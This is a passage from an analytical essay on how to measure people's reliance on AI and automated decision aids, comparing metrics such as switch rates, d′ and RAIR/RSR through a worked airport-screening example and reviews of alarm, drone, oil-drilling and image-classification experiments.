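The switch rate comes closest to showing that advice changed a decision, but it doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement. It also combines disagreements in which the aid is right with those in which the user is right, in proportions that depend on the system. If Ruth's errors are independent of the aids' errors, the better aid is right in 75% of its disagreements with her, and the weaker aid in only 33%. A higher switch rate at the desk with the better aid could therefore mean that she is more willing to defer to that aid, or that she can recognise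 her own mistakes after a second look.

When an experiment doesn't record participants' answers before showing them the advice, researchers can only infer the switch rate. Berger and colleagues treat the share of the no-advice group who disagreed with the AI on a case as the potential for change, then calculate how much of that potential the advised group realised. They set the rate to zero where the advised group appeared to move away from the advice. This avoids impossible negative rates, but it will tend to push the average upwards where advice has little effect, because chance movements towards the AI still count and those away from it don't.

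The gap a − b measures case-level discrimination directly and doesn't require people to answer before seeing the recommendation. But it also reflects what people already knew, so a positive gap doesn't prove that anyone evaluated the advice. If Ruth ignored the labels, her answers would still agree with 75% of the correct ones and 25% of the wrong ones, for a gap of 0.50. Seeing the labels reduced the gap to 0.30 at one desk and 0.25 at the other. Participants in the experiment by Suresh and colleagues agreed with correct recommendations about animals 17 percentage points more often than with wrong ones when the recommendations were hidden, and 13 points more often when they were shown.

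A larger gap does not necessarily mean better decisions either. If Ruth followed every label at the better desk, her gap would be zero, but she would make 90 correct decisions instead of 85. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because she would merely be complying. Their use of the term is defensible, but an airport that wants to find threats might prefer the 90 correct decisions. Whether she should always follow the aid depends on how her accuracy compares with the aid's.

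Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people distinguish a signal from noise, provides a version of the gap that accounts for a general tendency to accept or reject advice. It treats following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is z(a) − z(b), where a is the hit rate, b is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Bias is −½[z(a) + z(b)], which is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it. Measuring the two separately is useful because people who are equally good at spotting errors can follow advice at very different rates. The method requires an assumption about the shape of the underlying distributions, which Berger and colleagues take to be normal with equal variance. Sensitivity also has no finite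 value for someone who follows every correct recommendation or rejects every wrong one.

If the analysis uses all decisions, d′ credits people for their own knowledge, as a − b does. Berger and colleagues therefore calculate it only from cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Over all of Ruth's decisions at the weaker desk, d′ is 0.72, which suggests moderate discrimination. But when she and the aid disagreed, she switched to its answer 20% of the time when it was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of −0.59, which is worse than the 0 expected if she had switched at random.

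Schemmer and colleagues (2023) use those same disagreements to define two ratios, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep a right first answer when the AI's advice was wrong. Both are 1 for an ideal user. Switching at random gives ratios that sum to 1, such as a RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7 for someone who switches in 30% of disagreements, so a sum above 1 indicates some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

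Ruth's work at the two desks looks quite different depending on the measure. The switching figures assume that errors are independent and that she never changes an answer the aid agrees with.

| Measure | 90% aid | 60% aid | If she ignored the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 87% | 70% | 70% and 55% |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 66% | 75% |
| Switch rate | 57% | 33% | 0% |
| a − b | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
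| d′, all decisions | 1.03 | 0.72 | 1.35 |
| d′, disagreements only | 0.34 | −0.59 | No finite value |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| RSR | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Of these measures, RAIR and RSR are the most informative about how advice affected a person's answers. But like any measure restricted to initial disagreements, they leave out cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake, and they can be based on very few cases. Only seven or eight of Ruth's 100 bags at the better desk would count towards RSR.

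The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case (99% confidence interval, 0.3% to 32.9%), but lowered RSR compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval, 1.0% to 24.6%). According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues found in their own experiment that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. An improvement in either ratio is not enough to meet their definition of appropriate reliance, which requires a pair of values that makes the person and the AI together perform better than either would alone.

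Whether a gain in one ratio is worth a loss in the other depends on how often each kind of disagreement arises. With independent errors, the share of correct decisions is

c = h·r + (1 − h)·r·RAIR + h·(1 − r)·RSR

With the 90% aid, Ruth is wrong and the aid is right on 22.5 bags in 100, while she is right and the aid is wrong on 7.5. Raising RAIR by one point therefore adds three times as many correct decisions as raising RSR by one point. With the 60% aid, the figures are 15 and 30, so raising RSR by one point adds twice as many correct decisions as raising RAIR by one point. An explanation that raised RAIR by ten points and lowered RSR by ten would give her 1.5 more correct decisions per 100 bags with the 90% aid and 1.5 fewer with the 60% aid.

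## How much reliance a system's accuracy justifies

Suppose the airport opens another desk, where the aid labels 80% of bags correctly and the screener cannot tell which labels are wrong. If he follows every label, 80 of every 100 decisions are correct. If he follows 80 labels picked at random and does the opposite of the other 20, his match rate equals the aid's accuracy, but only 68 decisions are correct.

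Psychologists use the term probability matching for choosing an option about as often as it is right, instead of always choosing the likelier one. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe it as the extreme case of a human tendency to spread choices across options even when this lowers the total reward.

The loss is smaller if the screener uses his own judgement instead of reversing the label. If he judges 75% of bags correctly, his mistakes are independent of the aid's, and he ignores 20 labels at random, he makes 79 correct decisions and agrees with the aid on about 93 bags. He still can't gain by doing this, because he is slightly less accurate than the aid on the bags he decides alone.

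### When following everything is over-reliance

Schoeffer and colleagues would say that the screener who follows every label over-relies, since his match rate is 20 points above the aid's accuracy. He does over-rely in the sense that he has followed 20 wrong labels. The case-level definition also counts this as over-reliance. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, for example, treats accepting wrong ChatGPT answers as its main sign of maladaptive reliance. But if the airport trained the screener to lower his match rate to 80% without teaching him to read X-ray images, he would miss more threats and search more harmless bags.

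The convention makes sense for an audit, where someone who already has the right answers wants to count the errors that got through. It is also a sensible target for people who can recognise nearly every error. If a spelling checker is right 80% of the time, a good speller who accepts all its suggestions is careless, because she could have spotted the bad ones. Someone who can't spot them should be judged against the best result achievable with the knowledge he has. Most users fall in between, so the right match rate depends on how much they can tell about each case.

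### What a person knows about the case

Ruth judges 75% of bags correctly without help, but she is surer about some bags than others. Suppose she is 95% sure that a bag is harmless, which is odds of 19 to 1, and then the aid, which is 80% accurate, labels it "threat". If the aid is equally accurate on threats and harmless bags, it is four times as likely to give this label to a bag with a threat as to one without. If its errors are also independent of hers, she should divide her odds by four. That leaves 4.75 to 1, or a probability of about 83%, so she should keep her answer. If she had been only 70% sure, the label would have cut her chance of being right to about 37%, and she should have switched.

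In general, if a person is right with probability p and disagrees with a system of accuracy r on a two-way question, the odds that the person is right are

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) / r]

This is above 1 only when p is greater than r. When errors are equally harmful, a person should therefore keep their own answer if their confidence in it exceeds the system's accuracy, and otherwise switch to the system's answer. If the system gives a trustworthy confidence level for each case, that level replaces r.

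The 83% figure assumes independent errors, but the comparison of p with r does not. When two people answer a yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them is right, so over many such disagreements the more accurate person is right more often, however much their errors overlap. But r must be the system's accuracy on the same kind of case as p. If the bags that look clear to Ruth are also easy for the aid, it may be right on 97% of them, and she should then accept its answer even when she is 95% sure of her own.

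The effect on match rates is clearer over a full set of bags. Suppose Ruth is 95% sure on half of them and 55% sure on the other half, both figures are accurate, and her errors are independent of the aid's. Her unaided accuracy is still 75%. The table gives her match rate if she makes the best possible choice on every bag.

| Aid's accuracy | Best response to a disagreement | Match rate | Correct decisions |
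|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always keep her answer | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | Switch only when 55% sure | 79.5% | 77.5% |
| 80% | Switch only when 55% sure | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | Switch only when 55% sure | 93% | 92.5% |
| 97% | Always switch | 100% | 97% |

Her match rate is above the aid's accuracy in every row except the first, so by the totals convention she over-relies at nearly every desk, even though she is making the best use of what she knows. The best match rate also rises unevenly with accuracy. It jumps by about 25 points as accuracy passes 55%, because the aid becomes more reliable than her weaker guesses, but it rises by only 13.5 points between the 60% aid and the 90% aid. A researcher who plotted match rate against accuracy could easily mistake this pattern for overreaction at one point and insensitivity along most of the range.

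### Unequal costs and rare threats

So far a missed threat has cost no more than an unnecessary search. Airports don't see it that way. If a miss costs L and a needless search costs k, the screener should search whenever the probability of a threat is above

k / (k + L)

With equal costs the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a needless search, it is 1%.

The chance that an alarm is right depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of bags that contain a threat. If one bag in 1,000 contains a threat, and an aid correctly labels 90% of threats and 90% of harmless bags, then in a million bags it flags 900 of the 1,000 threats and 99,900 harmless bags, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is right. Human-factors researchers call the proportion of alarms that are right the positive predictive value. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response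 to Warnings of Danger* that it is often low even for very sensitive detectors.

The aid is 90% accurate, but how a screener with no other information should respond to its alarms depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless search. If the two are equally bad, he should ignore every alarm. He then has a match rate of 90% and makes the correct decision 99.9% of the time, but he catches no threats. If a miss is between 111 and about 9,000 times as bad, he should search only the flagged bags, which gives a match rate of 100%. Above that range, he should search every bag, and his match rate falls to 10%.

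Overcautious alarms also do harm. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov and colleagues (2026) cite the 2010 blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 workers. The death toll may have been higher because the rig's general alarm had been turned off to keep false alarms from waking people at 3 a.m.

### The cost of checking

A person can often also investigate before deciding. A check that reveals the truth is worth making if its burden is smaller than the harm from the error it might prevent, multiplied by the chance of that error. If wrongly trusting an alarm and wrongly dismissing it are equally harmful, a check is most useful when the alarm is as likely to be true as false, and least useful when it is almost certainly one or the other. If errors have no consequences, no check is worth the effort, which is a problem for laboratory studies. *Understanding the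 influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of face-matching experiments, acknowledges that wrong decisions had no consequences for participants, who may have agreed with the AI more readily as a result.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to alarms when checking them takes time away from other work. In one experiment, 80 students ran a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm system flagged containers as faulty while the students did mental arithmetic to order supplies. They could send a flagged container for rework, let it pass, or check it. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the orders, but it always showed whether the product was faulty. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. A correct response to a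 container earned two points and a wrong one lost two.

When 90% of alarms are true, checking one saves an average of 0.4 points over acting on it, and when 10% are true, checking one saves the same amount over ignoring it. Yet students in the 90% group most often acted on the alarm without checking. Students in the 10% group checked nearly all of their alarms, although almost every check found nothing wrong, and no student ignored 90% or more of them.

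Their caution meant that 98% of their responses to alarms were correct in the 10% group, against 87% in the 90% group. It also slowed them down. In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students completed about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 in a separate experiment where nobody could check. Measured by points alone, they checked too much when alarms were mostly false, or too little when alarms were mostly true. A simpler explanation is that they thought it worse to miss a faulty container than to rework a good one. In that case, they were applying the threshold rule with their own weighting of the two errors instead of the experimenters'.

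### Separating too much reliance from misplaced reliance

Guo and colleagues propose a framework that uses these ideas to score people. At the desk with the 80% aid, Ruth's answer differs from the aid's on 70 of 200 bags. She is sure of her answer on 23 of the 70, and 19 of those answers are right. She is unsure on the other 47, and 11 of those answers are right.

Guo and colleagues' baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. Always following gives 160 correct decisions and never following gives 150, so the baseline is 160. Their benchmark is the expected score of the ideal decision-maker, who would keep Ruth's answer in the 23 cases where she was sure and switch to the AI's in the other 47, for 175 correct decisions. The difference of 15 is the most anyone could gain by combining Ruth's judgement with the AI's.

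Guo and colleagues split a real person's shortfall from the benchmark into two losses. They calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as that person did. The reliance loss is the benchmark minus this restricted score, and the discrimination loss is the restricted score minus the person's actual score. They express both as fractions of the possible gain, which is 15 decisions here.

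If Ruth follows the aid in all 70 disagreements, she scores 160, and her whole loss is reliance loss. If she follows it in 47 disagreements chosen at random, her reliance loss is zero, because 47 is the ideal number, but she scores only about 157. Like Marta, she would have done better to follow the aid every time.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three published experiments. In one of them, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that always following it was close to ideal, and participants almost always did worse than if they had done so. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI together can outperform either alone. They also found that participants who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw heatmaps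 explaining its predictions, but a similar reliance loss. This is slightly surprising, since the accuracy figure is the same for every review. The figure may have helped participants compare the AI's reliability with their own confidence, as the threshold rule requires.

Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The participants did better with the AI than either would have done alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations improved performance where the AI was right and worsened it where the AI was wrong. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging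 which questions to follow it on. Reducing their reliance on all questions alike would therefore have helped little, and Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail.

In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who saw the AI's prediction at the outset scored about the same as those who saw it only after making their own. However, the baseline was slightly higher for the first group, so that group made worse use of the information it had.

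The benchmark is weak when nearly every case is unique, as with hotel reviews, because researchers can't estimate from the data how often the AI is right on cases of that kind. An ideal decision-maker fitted directly to the results in effect knows the outcome of each case. Guo and colleagues treat its score as an upper bound and use it for their main analysis, though they say a more cautious version, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. Part of any discrimination loss measured against the upper bound arises because participants lacked information that the ideal decision-maker had.

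### Responses to alarms

People often seem to make the mistake of probability matching when they respond to unreliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, and only about 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

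If the two kinds of error are equally bad and nothing distinguishes one alarm from another, people make a mistake when they match the share of alarms they respond to with the share that are true. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who matches is right 62.5% of the time. When 25% are true, someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, and someone who matches is again right 62.5% of the time. When 50% are true, all of these policies do equally well. If one kind of error is worse than the other, that can change whether it is better to respond to every alarm or to none. For example, someone who thinks missing a true alarm is more than three times as bad as responding to a false one should respond to every alarm even when only 25% are true. Responding to a random share of alarms would still be no better than the better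 of those two policies.

The alarms in this experiment did differ in urgency, however, which was signaled by their color (green, yellow or red) and sound. A student could have followed a sensible rule, such as answering every red alarm and ignoring every green one, and still had a middling overall response rate. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), a dissertation with the same number of students and the same alarm reliabilities, reports that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates "modestly but significantly". Such rules could explain part of the matching, but probably not most of it.

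Average response rates can also look like matching when many individuals don't match at all. Manzey and colleagues found this in the experiment where nobody could check the alarms. The 56 students practised on 100 containers with feedback, saw a table of exactly how often the system was right and wrong, and then responded to 200 more containers without feedback. In the last 100, the average response rate rose with the share of true alarms and nearly equalled it for shares up to 50%. But 35 of the 56 students responded to at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%.

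When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students responded to almost all of them, and none ignored almost all. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored nearly every alarm, 16 answered only some, and 3 answered nearly every one. Among those who answered only some, the share they answered was generally higher than the share that were true. When 10% were true, for example, they answered 20%. Manzey and colleagues think these students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and settled on a compromise.

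About 10% of students were therefore at the extremes in one experiment, compared with over 60% in the other. Manzey and colleagues had told their students the system's exact reliability and paid them for correct responses, which makes the all-or-none rule easier to work out. Whether participants can check the alarms may also matter. Manzey and colleagues report that, in Bliss's later review of his own studies, at most 12% of participants used an extreme strategy when they could verify alarms, compared with up to 52% when they could not.

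### Bets on basketball

In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder, Canfield and colleagues (2022) compared people's behavior with a probability-matching model. Participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. Some had a highly reliable AI, others a less reliable one, and a control group had none. The researchers measured compliance, defined as following advice to bet, separately from reliance, defined as following advice to pass.

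The AI's recommendations improved performance, and participants with the better AI were more accurate than those with the weaker one. They were also more likely to follow advice to pass, but no more likely to follow advice to bet. Only compliance with the weaker AI fitted the matching model. Matching isn't the best policy for someone who has only the recommendation to go on, so departing from it isn't necessarily a mistake. Elder and colleagues still conclude that participants undervalued the advice.

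The payments may explain why the two kinds of advice had different effects. They rewarded risk-taking, and when a winning bet pays well enough, it makes sense to bet even on a team that will probably lose. Advice to bet then matches what people would have done anyway. Advice to pass is more likely to change a decision, and Elder and colleagues found that most of the AI's value came from this advice.

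### Noisy images

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) reached a much more favourable verdict in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. They asked 132 people to identify distorted pictures of everyday things such as bears, bicycles and ovens. Each person sorted 256 pictures into 16 categories, 192 of them with an AI's help and 64 without. Forty-four participants worked with each of three versions of the AI, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. The display shaded the categories that the AI rated as likely, with darker green for higher confidence. Participants gave an answer and rated their own confidence, then learned the correct answer.

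All three versions of the AI improved performance, including the one less accurate than the participants. People working with this version did better than it would have done alone, so they can't just have copied its answers. To see how much better participants could have done, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues calculated the accuracy of someone who gave the right answer whenever either the person or the AI would have been right alone. Participants came close to this level with every version, and the researchers describe their use of the AI as nearly optimal.

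That standard is much harder to meet than the one in the alarm experiments. At the desk with the 80% aid, at least one of Ruth and the aid is right on 95% of bags, but with the information she has, Ruth can be right on at most 87.5%. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues accept that nobody could have followed such a policy, since it requires knowing which of the two is right. Participants in their task could also, in principle, exceed the standard. Someone who saw that a blurred shape was an animal, and noticed that the AI's second choice was "bear", could get the right answer when neither the person nor the AI would have alone.

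The participants had far more information than someone who hears an alarm and knows only how often such alarms are true. They had both things the threshold rule requires, since they could see the picture and the AI's confidence was informative about each case. The researchers add that people are experts at recognising everyday objects and so know when they are unsure, that rating their confidence may have made participants think harder, and that feedback let them learn what the AI was good at. These conditions applied to every participant, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The 16 categories probably helped too, because recognising that a suggested answer fits a blurred picture is often easier than coming up with the answer.

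## Experiments in which users learn from outcomes

A person who finds out after every decision whether the system was right can count its mistakes, and in principle should be able to judge its accuracy quickly. Suppose a screener learns what was in every bag but doesn't know whether the aid is 90% or 60% accurate. Each correct label multiplies the odds that it is the better aid by 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6), and each wrong label divides them by 4 (0.4 divided by 0.1). Starting from even odds, four mistakes in ten labels make it about 22 to 1 that this is the weaker aid, while one mistake in ten makes it nearly 10 to 1 that it is the better one.

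In this calculation, one wrong label outweighs three correct ones. When mistakes are rare, a sensible person should react more strongly to a mistake than to a success. People do sometimes overreact to a machine's mistakes, as researchers often say, but a stronger reaction to mistakes is not enough to show that they have.

The calculation assumes feedback on every bag, but the airport's screeners get it only for the bags they search. In most of the experiments below, participants see the outcome of every trial, which makes learning easier than it is in many jobs.

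### A warning light and nothing else

Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, asked 30 people to play inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. On each trial, a red light came on to indicate a faulty glass or stayed off to indicate a good one. The participant, who could not see the glass, chose to examine it or pass it, and the screen then showed its true condition. After ten practice trials with a system that was never wrong, each participant did 30 trials with each of seven systems, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. Participants knew that each set of 30 trials used a different system but not how accurate it was.

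This design avoids most of the baseline problem. The inspectors knew nothing about a glass except what the light indicated, so an inspector who ignored the light and guessed evenly at random would match any of the seven systems about half the time. If the inspectors' match rates differ between systems, so does their reliance.

Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the systems after one trial. After five trials, the order of the average ratings matched the order of the systems' accuracy, and by trial 25 both the ratings and participants' estimates of each system's accuracy had stabilised. But these are averages over 30 people, each of whom had seen very little by trial five. The 90% system made exactly one mistake in every ten trials, so about half of the participants would not have seen it fail by then. Yu and colleagues spread every system's mistakes evenly in this way, which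 made the task easier than if mistakes had come in runs.

Behaviour changed less than beliefs did. Yu and colleagues report match rates by the accuracy participants believed the system had, not by its actual accuracy. Over all trials, the match rate rose by about half a percentage point for each point of believed accuracy, from 80% when participants thought the system was right 60% of the time to 94% when they thought it was right 90% of the time. The relationship was much weaker at the start of a block than at the end.

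| Believed accuracy | Match rate, trials 1–5 | Match rate, trials 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 21–30% | 82% | 54% |
| 41–50% | 94% | 56% |
| 51–60% | 90% | 75% |
| 61–70% | 86% | 77% |
| 71–80% | 93% | 79% |
| 81–90% | 96% | 94% |
| 91–100% | 98% | 98% |

Participants began by following the light almost regardless of how accurate they thought it was, and became more selective with experience. Even by the end, those who thought the system was right 51% to 80% of the time followed it on only about three trials in four, although on that belief they should have followed it every time. Participants who put a system's accuracy at 21–30% followed it slightly more often than not, even though a light that is wrong 70% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time if you do the opposite of what it indicates.

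### Alarms that people can check

The clearest evidence on how quickly users learn comes from an experiment in Schuler's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*. The 125 students flew a simulated drone, using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an automated aid announced whether four images on a second screen contained a threat. They could switch screens to check the images, which always showed whether there was a threat, but they couldn't see the tracking display while doing so. Each student completed 100 ten-second trials, with feedback on accuracy after each one. Schuler did not tell them how reliable the aid was.

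Five groups of 25 participants used the aid. Its overall accuracy varied only from 62% to 70% between groups, but the share of alarms that were true varied from 18% to 67%. Schuler recorded whether participants looked at the images before responding. Someone who follows an alarm without looking can't be agreeing with it because of their own judgement, so there is no need to subtract a baseline for agreement that would have happened anyway. The table compares the first 25 trials with the last 25.

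| True alarms | Followed without checking | Ignored without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 33% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

In the first 25 trials, the group whose alarms were true 67% of the time followed them blindly only 8 percentage points more often than the group whose alarms were true 18% of the time. The difference grew to 35 points in the next 25 trials and 48 points in the last 25, almost as large as the 49-point difference in how often the alarms were true. Participants heard 11 to 15 alarms in each set of 25 trials, so most of the adjustment happened within about 30 alarms.

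The results also allow a rough estimate of how often people followed alarms they didn't check. At first, every group followed at least three-quarters of these alarms. By the end, the group for which 18% of all alarms were true followed 14% of the alarms they didn't check, the group for which 33% were true followed 39%, and the other three groups followed 85% or more. As with the warning light, people began by trusting the alarms and mostly learned when to stop following them.

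These figures are noisy. Individuals differed widely, and the group with 46% true alarms checked unusually often from the beginning. The degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated each participant's four sets of trials as independent, which would overstate the statistical certainty. The difference between the best and worst alarms is probably too large for this to matter much.

A correct answer about threats earned up to five points, and Schuler estimates that looking at the images lowered the tracking score by about four points. Given those numbers, participants should never have checked the images. They should have followed every alarm if more than half were true, ignored every alarm otherwise, and always assumed there was no threat when no alarm sounded. In the last 25 trials they still checked between 40% and 65% of alarms. Total scores rose by 40 to 50 points between the first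 and last quarters, though some of that gain may have come from practice with the joystick.

The two groups with the least accurate aids had the best total scores. Threats were rare in those groups, so a participant who reported no threat on every trial would have been right 80% or 90% of the time. In a later experiment in the dissertation, participants who were told how likely the aid was to be right adjusted only slightly faster than those who had to find out for themselves.

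### Drilling for oil

*Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with an online game in which players drill for oil on a map of 1,024 cells. Each click reveals one cell's yield, and some cells carry an environmental penalty that reduces the score. Players made 25 clicks on each of three maps. A control group of 27 played without help, and 435 others saw a suggested cell before each click. The suggestions came from a model with high, medium or low accuracy, which Solans and colleagues set by adding different amounts of random displacement to good suggestions. Players didn't know how accurate the suggestions were.

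The feedback was less complete than in the previous two experiments. Players learned the yield only of the cell they drilled, even when the system had suggested a different one. Neighbouring cells had similar yields, so players could sometimes guess the yield of the suggested cell. But a player who stopped following the system after one bad suggestion would get little further evidence about its accuracy.

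Because players had so many options, Solans and colleagues measured the distance between the suggestion and the player's click instead of a match rate. After the initial play, the distance with the low-accuracy system was close to the average for two randomly chosen cells (about 16.6 cells), and they conclude that players basically ignored the system from then on. Players clicked closer to the suggestions of the more accurate systems.

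Some of that closeness may not come from reliance. A good system and a good player will both find the area with the most oil, so their choices will be close even if the player ignores the suggestions. Random points are therefore a poor baseline. A better one would be the distance between the control group's clicks and the suggestions they never saw. The finding about the low-accuracy system is better supported, because the distance there showed no sign of influence.

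Players' median scores per click were 70, 75 and 77 out of 100 with the low-, medium- and high-accuracy systems. The systems alone would have scored 33, 48 and 74. Players without help scored 80, 66 and 61 on the easy, medium and hard maps, and players with help scored 88, 71 and 62. According to the paper's map-by-map figures, even the best system scored lower than unaided players on each map (69, 65 and 60). Those figures are hard to reconcile with its overall median of 74, because an overall median can't be higher than the median for every map. Whichever figures are right, players who received suggestions from a fairly weak system did no worse than players without them, and did clearly better on the easy and medium maps.

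### One aid at a time, or several mixed together

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, tested whether people can keep track of two aids with different accuracies. Students had about two seconds to judge whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, and received feedback after every trial. One aid was right 82% of the time and the other 50%, and each had its own avatar. In the first experiment, 36 students completed a session of 400 trials with each aid and a third session without an aid.

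Zhang and colleagues don't report a match rate, but they compare participants' accuracy when the aid was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. The gap between the two is a good measure of reliance. Suppose a person gives the aid's answer in a share s of cases, regardless of whether it is right, and their own answer in the rest. If their unaided accuracy is h, they are right in s + (1 − s)·h of cases when the aid is right and in (1 − s)·h when it is wrong, so the gap equals s. Someone who ignores the aid has a gap of zero, however accurate the aid is. The measure only works if the cases the aid gets wrong are no harder for the person than the others, which was true here because the researchers fixed the rate of wrong suggestions for the same few shapes. By this measure, Ruth's reliance falls from 50 points at the desk with the 90% aid to 35 points at the one with the 60% aid.

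When each aid had its own session, participants relied on the 82% aid but not detectably on the useless 50% aid. They were clearly more accurate when the 82% aid was right than when it was wrong, but with the 50% aid there was no significant difference. The aids had a small influence overall. Averaged over both aids, participants' accuracy was 8 points higher when the aid was right than when it was wrong for difficult shapes, and 4 points higher for easy ones. On difficult shapes, participants were about 2 points more accurate with the 82% aid than with the 50% aid.

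The results may understate how much people relied on the 82% aid. Zhang and colleagues excluded four participants who were wrong more than half the time when this aid gave bad advice on difficult shapes, on the grounds that they weren't engaging with the task. But someone who followed nearly all of the aid's advice would also have been wrong that often.

The second experiment gave 36 other students the same task with the good aid, the useless aid and no aid in random order within each session. Participants were still more accurate when a suggestion was right than when it was wrong, at least on difficult shapes. But when Zhang and colleagues analyzed right and wrong suggestions separately, they found no significant difference between the aids. They suggest that participants either couldn't tell the aids apart or concentrated on judging each suggestion instead of its source.

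Even so, overall accuracy was higher with the 82% aid than with the 50% aid. That can happen without any learning. For the person described above, the share of correct decisions is

c = (1 − s)·h + s·r

so it rises by s points for each point of accuracy that the aid gains. If participants gave both aids' answers in 8% of cases, the better aid would raise their accuracy by 2.6 points although they treated the two exactly alike. The lesson for the airport is that screeners who alternate between desks by the day may learn which aid is better, but screeners who switch from bag to bag may not, even with immediate feedback.

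### The 70% threshold

Several papers mention 70% accuracy as a turning point, but they mean different things by it. The best-known version comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. As Schuler summarises it, an aid does more good than harm only if it is right more than about 70% of the time. This threshold compares performance with and without an aid, and doesn't mean that users notice anything or change their behaviour at 70%.

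If anything, the finding that aids below 70% accuracy can make people perform worse implies that people keep paying attention to them. An inaccurate aid can lower someone's performance only if the person follows some of its bad advice or spends time on it. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the threshold at around 75% and warn that people may continue to depend on an aid below it, even when they would do better to ignore it.

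There is also no reason to expect the same threshold in every task. An aid harms someone who follows every recommendation if it is less accurate than they are. The threshold is therefore 75% for Ruth, perhaps 95% for an expert, and 50% for someone who can only guess at a yes-or-no question. The inspectors in the glass factory couldn't see the glasses, so a light that was right 60% of the time could only help them. People who choose well when to follow an aid can also gain from one that is less accurate than they are, as the oil drillers did. The 70% figure is probably best treated as a rough average over the tasks researchers happened to study.

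Yu and colleagues propose a 70% threshold. In their experiment, trust rose during a block when the system was more than 70% accurate and fell when it was less accurate. But trust should rise whenever a system turns out better than people expected, so the crossover may reflect expectations that participants had formed from ten perfect practice trials and from the other systems they had encountered. Match rates, unlike trust, fell both just above and just below 70%. Between the first five trials and the last five, they fell by 14 points among participants who thought the system was 71–80% accurate and by 9 points among those who thought it was 61–70% accurate.

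Schuler reaches a similar number in a meta-analysis of 22 articles in which participants used an aid while also doing a second task. For each additional percentage point in the share of alarms that were true, the share that participants followed without checking rose by 0.74 points. For silences, the figure was 0.89 points. Participants also checked less as the aid became more accurate. Blind following overtook checking when about 70% of alarms or 60% of silences were correct, which Schuler interprets as the point where people switch from verifying an aid to trusting it.

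This is at least a threshold in behaviour, but it applies to the share of alarms that are true, or of silences that are correct, and neither share has to be close to overall accuracy. One aid in Schuler's own experiment was right 62% of the time overall, but only 18% of its alarms were true, while 96% of its silences were correct. The data on checking come from only three articles for alarms and two for silences. In the drone experiment, where participants could learn from feedback, those who didn't check went from mostly ignoring alarms to mostly following them when somewhere between 33% and 46% of alarms were true. That range is much closer to the 50% threshold that the scoring rewarded than to 70%.

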